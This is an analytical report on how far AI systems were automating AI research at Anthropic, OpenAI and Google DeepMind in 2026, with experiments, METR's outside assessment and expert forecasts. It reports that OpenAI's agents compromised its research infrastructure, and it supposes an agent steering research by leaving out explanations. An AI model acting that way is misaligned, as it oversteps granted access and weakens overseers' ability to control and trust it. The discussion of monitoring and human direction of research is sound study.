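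The new model never took over the research. Peter Bentley, a biologist and computer scientist at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead to real self-improvement. He told Live Science that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. It seems a system could reach general AI without improving its own hardware, since people could keep supplying the chips without directing the research. Testing is a more serious problem, because a leaderboard for logic puzzles cannot show whether a model has become a better teacher or manager.

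### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the training code of a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Comparisons between the models are more reliable because they all started from the same code.

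A second experiment left more to the agents. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

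The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents had many more hours than the two researchers, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. More importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so part of the 97% may have come from methods that suited little beyond the experimental set-up.

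Anthropic also tested models' judgement within research sessions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

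The researchers had gone astray in all 129 cases, so their choices were easy to beat. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher went astray more than two-thirds of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence that models are getting better at such choices, though each choice concerns only the next step.

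### Papers written by AI

Some systems also choose the research idea. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates a hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three such papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, whose reviewers did not know who had written them. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

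A few acceptances are little evidence of how often a system produces good research. If each of its papers had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, at least one of three would be accepted about half the time. Companies also don't have to disclose their rejections. And reviewers often disagree, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

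### Shadow evaluations

In that paper, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues therefore tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They chose two unpublished papers, so that no agent could look up the findings, and gave the main question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data that a model learned from.

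Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for graphics processors and full web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as reviewers would and rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made forecasts beforehand had wrongly expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

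The problems began when early results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests on data it had partly made up. It then spent the remaining days on a paper claiming no such method could work. One of the original authors called this conclusion a "huge leap".

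Neither agent made good use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a researcher might have started again. Both stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was much the same, although this agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent nearly everything in just over two days. The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' software after some trial runs, which is roughly what AIDE² does. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and the main problems remained. Unlike AIDE², it had no benchmark for rejecting bad rewrites.

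Two papers are a very small sample, and the bar was high because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the faults were serious enough that a neutral reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too. The results apply to the models of mid-2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers could not test Fable 5 as the main agent because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

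### Checkable and open-ended research

The table compares these experiments by who set the goal and what determined whether the AI succeeded. It also includes ResearchGym, a benchmark in which Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent the data and scoring method from five published papers, but not the papers' own solutions, and asked it to improve on existing methods.

| Experiment | Who set the goal | What judged success | Result |
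|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Engineers | Automatic score | Beat the best known solution to some problems |
| AIDE² | Weco's staff | Scores on hidden data | Matched or beat an agent built by people |
| A-Evolve-Training | Contest organisers | Leaderboard score | Just below the best human entry |
| Anthropic's speed exercise | Anthropic's staff | Timing and correctness checks | Far above a skilled researcher |
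| Anthropic's supervision problem | Anthropic's staff | Score on a scale fixed in advance | Far above two researchers |
| ResearchGym | Authors of published papers | The papers' own measures | Beat the existing methods in 1 of 15 attempts |
| AI Scientist | Sakana's staff, with AI choosing the ideas | Reviewers | One of three workshop papers above the threshold |
| Shadow evaluations | Authors of unpublished papers | Those authors | Both papers rejected |

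People set the overall goal in every experiment. AI did best where they also supplied a score that a computer could calculate, because an agent can then try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works, even if most are poor. *MetaRSI / RSI2* states as a law that self-improvement is possible only in fields where results can be checked, however capable the AI is.

ResearchGym shows that an agent can fail even when it has a score to measure its progress. Its agent failed 14 times out of 15. The agent ran on GPT-5, an older model than those in most of the other experiments, which may explain some of the failures. But the tasks also required a new method that beat strong existing work, and a score helps little until an agent has an idea that is at least partly right.

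Some open-ended research could also become checkable. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many faults that the agents could not fix. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their judgments to train better research agents, much as they use automatic checks in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so it is unknown whether the reviewers could tell the difference or would have rejected any paper.

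Better automatic reviewers would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into judging results and deciding what is worth judging, and a reviewer helps only with the first. AIDE² can measure which of two agents scores higher on Weco's tasks, but it cannot check whether Weco chose the right tasks.

How much this matters for the route to general AI depends on the work that remains. If that work is mostly raising scores that people have already defined, loops like these could do a large part of it, leaving people to choose the scores. If it requires many of the kind of decisions the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations, people will have much more to do. The researchers who ran those evaluations say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

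## What AI companies' own records show

The companies that build the leading models are best placed to know how much of their research is open-ended and how much of it AI already does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on this in 2026, but they counted different things, so a high figure from one company and a low figure from another may describe similar ways of working.

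### Code written by Claude

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code its staff merged into their shared codebase in May 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. An engineer can describe a change in one sentence, read the result and merge it without writing any of the code, so these percentages show very little about who decided what to write. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

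The same filing reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported eight times the 2021–2024 level for the second quarter. If both figures count the same thing, output rose more than fivefold within about three months. More likely, the two counts differ, or agents had begun to produce a lot of low-value code. Which explanation is right matters because the square-root formula that converted eight times the code into a researcher uplift of 2.83 would convert 45 times the code into 6.7.

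Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and because of how it framed the questions. When staff later said the Claude Mythos model made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it.

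By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The estimates came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

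The growth in these answers could still be informative. If people exaggerated by the same factor each time, a doubling in the answers would reflect a real doubling. But the exaggeration may have grown too, since people use better models for more tasks that they would never have done by hand.

### The share of research that Claude led

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, so it fits the assisted route rather than the autonomous one. Anthropic's use of "led" resembles the "leads" level on Epoch AI's scale, and work at that level counts as assisted no matter how many tasks reach it.

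The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role grew, because the measure counts only work in which AI's contribution passes a threshold. Suppose AI counts as leading a task once it does 80% of the work. If its contribution to every task rose from 75% to 85%, the share of tasks it led would jump from zero to 100%. But if its contribution rose from 10% to 75%, that share would stay at zero.

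Anthropic's own models did the rating. A project's record includes what the agent wrote and what people typed to it, but it may leave out an idea that a researcher had in a meeting the week before. A model relying on that record would then give the agent too much credit. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the same work, preferably without seeing the model's ratings.

Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, so the 26% is consistent with people at the company handing over larger and larger tasks while still choosing what those tasks are.

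### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI publishes more about the tasks. In September 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". By the company's definition, people direct such a system and give it clearly specified pieces of research, the longest of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its people worked. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the people worked.

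An hour of an agent's time is not worth the same as an hour of a person's, and many agents can run side by side on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Spending on AI also shows how quickly staff have adopted agents, but not how much faster the research went. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives a figure of $2,400 for October. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than before.

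Success rates are more useful. The November report estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received without any help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

- For monitoring training runs, it was 79%.
- For writing the code that serves models to users, it was 25%.

A failing training run usually shows clear signs of trouble, which may explain part of the difference. Staff also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability if staff give them harder tasks as they improve, and faster if staff have learned which tasks suit them.

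For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Such outcomes are common in open-ended research, so the published rates are probably least informative about the work most important to setting research direction. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half.

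OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to measuring who sets the direction of research, and it favours the assisted route.

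The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, though. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, even if the project's code runs to thousands of lines. An agent could also steer a project by presenting one explanation of the results and leaving out another. OpenAI would count that text as analysis, even if the researcher simply accepted the agent's view of what to do next.

Events at OpenAI in the summer give better evidence about authority. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that runs its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it moved work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The following week, the number of processors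 assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

People could evidently still stop the work, and they did. But stopping one line of research mostly moved its computing power to other lines. A company that wanted to slow AI research as a whole, for example to keep people in charge of it, would need to restrict more than one model.

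### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

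The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of over 90%. If an engineer corrects an agent once and the agent writes every line, Anthropic would count the code as Claude's, and Google DeepMind would count the change as one that needed a person. Neither figure shows how important the correction was. The engineer might have fixed a misspelt file name or decided to try a different method.

The steady index is also compatible with a good deal of help from AI. As improvements get harder to find, keeping a steady pace takes more research effort. AI may have supplied some of that extra effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

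*My picture of the present in AI*, which predates these reports, gave an outside estimate that the speed-up at Google DeepMind was well below that at its rivals, because its models were worse at coding and at acting as agents. It noted that many of the company's staff might be using Anthropic's models instead.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors. His account gives a different impression from the October figures, perhaps because the situation had changed or because he was describing the same assistance more enthusiastically. He gave no number, so the October report is the better evidence, and it doesn't suggest that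 AI was directing the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from the companies themselves. The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment from Anthropic, though it gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

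*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of the information it had from Anthropic. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

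METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration for the model card of Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

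| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's model card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement. METR could not determine which explanation is right, and the drop is a good reason to take the lower end of its range seriously. The acceleration is still hard to dismiss entirely, because even the least favourable analysis gives a figure above one.

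The index has other weaknesses. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the industry, apparently connected with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Direction-setting is one of the hardest kinds of work to check. A company's models could therefore start improving twice as fast on this index while their research taste kept improving at the old rate.

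METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR's team disagreed about how to weigh these reasons. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central estimate to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

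### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If progress is going at twice the old rate, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without AI progress would go at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

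The guess rests partly on ruling out another cause, since METR is confident that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster. But METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. For the guess to be right, AI must have become the main cause during 2026, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a far larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

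1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if software normally supplies 60% of progress, it has to improve about 2.7 times as fast.
2. Better software in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 for software, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.
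3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months, it may need to be about tenfold.

Cotra observes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR's plausible range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times. If software accounts for 60% of progress, the first two steps turn that range into a labour gain of about 2 to 19 times, and the low end is close to Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code. The staff who gave the 12-fold answer were also describing the newest internal model, which had probably existed for only a small part of the year in which METR measured the progress.

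Cotra compares the speedup to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. If Cotra is right, the effect is dramatic, but AI is still assisting people, because the researchers choose what to work on.

### Assistance and autonomous contributions

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. This puts Anthropic on the assisted route as of October 2026. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", and METR expects autonomous contributions to matter more soon.

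The finding comes largely from interviews, so it depends on how researchers understand their own work. They may underestimate how much an assistant shapes their choices, but they have little obvious reason to invent the difference between assistance and autonomy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

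More autonomous contributions would make the company more likely to change routes, though they wouldn't be enough on their own, since people could still choose the problems. People who see agents complete whole projects will trust them with larger ones, and larger projects involve more decisions. An agent asked to "make training more efficient" has to choose between dozens of research directions. People might therefore let AI set the agenda without ever formally deciding to, as their requests gradually become vaguer.

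METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If METR is right, Anthropic can probably keep advancing for another year with people in charge, but an autonomous loop would benefit just as much, so the finding doesn't favour either route.

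### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about the bottlenecks. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

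McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply most strongly to the facts that would settle the question. If an AI system had begun to find major improvements by itself, for example, outsiders might learn about it late.

METR also discloses that one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this is a strong reason to think the estimate is biased upwards, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission is only partly independent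 of it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured the models' improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

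The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

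Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Fast progress attracts investors, but a figure above two would have crossed a threshold in the company's own safety policy. Anthropic therefore had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress, which makes it hard to correct for bias by discounting its claims. A more basic limitation is that the threshold concerns only the speed of progress and its cause, while the two routes differ in who makes the decisions.

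### Better measures of research automation

The research organisation RAND reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, which matches all three companies' records. RAND's finding covers only disclosed systems, and the models that do the most research at Anthropic are unreleased. However, METR saw data on those models and did not report an exception.

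Some improvements to the existing measures would take little effort. Redwood Research suggests that companies publish the exact wording of their staff surveys and say whether they consider the answers meaningful. It also suggests that they estimate how much AI speeds up labour, define that measure precisely and explain their reasoning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to computing rather than staff. These figures are harder to inflate than opinions, though they still measure who does the work more than who directs it.

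Other proposals would give outsiders more access. OpenAI wants governments to require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. McCandlish argues for outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. More access would help most in judging the pace of progress, because the decisive evidence on that question exists but outsiders cannot see it.

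Evidence on who sets direction may not exist yet, because none of the three companies has published a count of who makes the decisions. A company could log every project it starts or stops, noting whether a person or an AI system first proposed it and how often people overruled the AI. *Atria Dawn* describes a similar record for the goals and methods of a single model.

If staff overruled AI proposals less often over time, the AI might be making better proposals, or people might have stopped reading them carefully. To find out which, a company could occasionally slip in a seriously flawed proposal and see whether anyone objected. If staff caught most of the flawed proposals, they would still be directing the research, even if they rarely rejected the others.

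## Expert surveys and forecasts

Company records can show who directed AI research in 2026, but not who will direct it when general AI arrives. Researchers have asked experts about related matters in interviews, a pilot study and several large surveys. None of these included a question about which route experts expected, so any answer has to be inferred from replies to other questions.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

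The closest evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Seventeen of them described much the same path. AI first speeds up researchers' work, mainly by writing code. It then handles parts of the research while people set the high-level direction, and finally it runs complete research cycles by itself. General AI would come by the assisted route if it arrived during the first two stages, and by the autonomous route if the last stage produced it. Field and colleagues do not place general AI anywhere in this sequence. One professor expected competition to bring on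 the last stage, because people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them from the process.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. A doctoral student doubted that models would learn this soon, since most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical. A company researcher was more optimistic and thought that once models could evaluate and rank their own answers, progress would no longer depend on human time.

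Another company researcher thought the laboratories would gain more by selling AI to other industries than by automating everything themselves, because they know little about fields other than AI. If so, hospitals and law firms would help decide what AI learns to do in medicine and law, which favours the assisted route.

The sample was not random, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 participants through publications on self-improvement or through other participants. They also defined automation broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Today's AI arguably does this already, so someone could expect automation in this sense and still expect people to stay in charge.

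One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times in informal polls, but people there were still setting the direction. Even if the polls were accurate, reaching that milestone would be weak evidence about whether people will build general AI with AI assistance or narrow AI systems will reach it on their own.

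### METR's pilot study

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, whether AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that effective compute would see as much relative growth in any two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much, effective compute rises fourfold.

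| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. When asked instead to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, evidently doubting that replacing researchers would be enough to triple the pace.

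In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply general AI, while superforecasters were split. Many of the experts therefore thought the two events were closely connected, but they were not asked which would come first. With only eight experts, one or two different answers could move the median considerably, and METR calls the results merely suggestive.

The forecast is still open because the last two-year period that counts, 2027 and 2028, has not begun. The doubling that METR estimated in November 2026 falls short of a threefold acceleration and covers only one company.

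### Dates for general AI

Larger surveys have produced dates for general AI that are decades apart. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also depended heavily on whether researchers estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year when it would reach a given probability. Forecasting platforms gave much earlier dates, with a combined estimate of a 50% chance by 2030.

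Some forecasts define the arrival of general AI by people's opinions more than by the system's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an expert median of 2050 for the year in which more than half of its panel agrees that general AI exists. People already disagree about whether current models qualify, so agreement might come years after the system itself. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that general AI exists. They put it at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050.

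Metaculus uses a more concrete definition, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which may be harder to achieve than AI that does remote office work. But it leaves out long projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet it without being able to automate research. General AI by this definition could easily arrive while people still directed the research.

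The platforms' forecast for general AI is 2030, and METR's simpler model gives 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. These forecasts come from different people using different definitions, so they don't show that general AI will come first. A comparison is more meaningful when the same forecasters date both events.

### Forecasters who date both events

The AI Futures Project forecasts when two milestones in its model will arrive: the superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that the first would probably arrive in 2027. They gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

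They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028.
- Running the full AI Futures Model, and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives February 2027.

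These methods draw heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From two dates to a route

A forecaster might expect a superhuman AI researcher in July 2027 and expert-level general AI in December 2027. These dates are hypothetical but fit the AI Futures Project's forecasts. General AI would apparently arrive by the autonomous route, with AI running the research for the five months before it.

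But people may still be directing the research after the first milestone. The AI Futures Project defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. A real company can have both, and it might keep its human staff because they still improve the AI's choices or because it does not trust the AI. July is therefore the earliest likely date for a handover, and the forecaster needs a third date for the handover itself.

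The threshold matters too. Suppose the same forecaster expects AI with the abilities of a typical educated adult by March 2027.

| Threshold for general AI | Expected date | Route if the handover is in September 2027 | Route if the handover is in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical educated adult | March 2027 | Assisted | Assisted |
| Top experts in every field | December 2027 | Autonomous | Assisted |

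The bottom-right result is the least secure. If keeping people in charge until March slowed the research by more than three months, expert-level general AI would arrive after the handover, and the route would be autonomous instead.

The high threshold also partly determines the order of the two milestones. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything must also beat them at AI research, so it can hardly arrive much before the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters' estimate of the gap between the two is more informative than the order, since a longer gap leaves more time for a handover.

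### Why two medians are not enough

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. If someone's median is 2029 for undirected AI research and 2030 for general AI, those dates alone do not show that undirected research will probably come first.

As a simple example, suppose undirected research is equally likely to begin in 2027, 2029 or 2031, and general AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2032. The chance that undirected research comes first then depends on how the two dates are correlated.

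| How the dates go together | Possible pairs (undirected research, general AI) | Chance that undirected research comes first |
|---|---|---|
| General AI always follows a year later | 2027 and 2028, 2029 and 2030, 2031 and 2032 | 100% |
| The dates are unrelated | All nine combinations | 67% |
| The earliest handover goes with the latest general AI | 2027 and 2032, 2029 and 2028, 2031 and 2030 | 33% |

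The medians are the same in every row. The top row could describe a world in which undirected research always takes a year to produce general AI. The bottom row could describe a world in which AI might turn out to be excellent at research and poor at everything else, so that people hand over the research early and then wait a long time for general AI. If AI instead acquires broad abilities sooner, people reach general AI before they hand over the research.

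The two dates probably move together to a large extent. More chips or better algorithms would bring both forward, and undirected research could itself speed up the arrival of general AI. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of both dates and still be fairly sure of their order. In the top row, each date could fall anywhere within a four-year range, yet the order is certain.

Even the order of events is not quite enough to answer the question, since general AI must also result from the undirected research. A survey could avoid these problems by setting a threshold for general AI and asking who will be directing the research that first reaches it. Modellers could also count how often each event comes first in their simulations, but in the AI Futures Model the count would largely reflect the assumption that general ability follows from research ability.

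### What the companies and their critics expect

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures for AI. It considered a levelling-off of progress unlikely and thought the evidence pointed to people continuing to set the direction with AI assistance, at least for a while, rather than AI systems building their own successors. It called full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" but warned that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

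Some of the company's leaders have since sounded less sure that people will stay involved for long. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, one of its co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. Neither statement gives a date for general AI.

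*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats recursive improvement mainly as a way to get from general AI to superintelligence. The other ways it lists are further scaling, new kinds of AI and large collectives of agents. The paper therefore presents two forms of the autonomous route, the closed research loop and the network of agents, as possible developments after general AI arrives.

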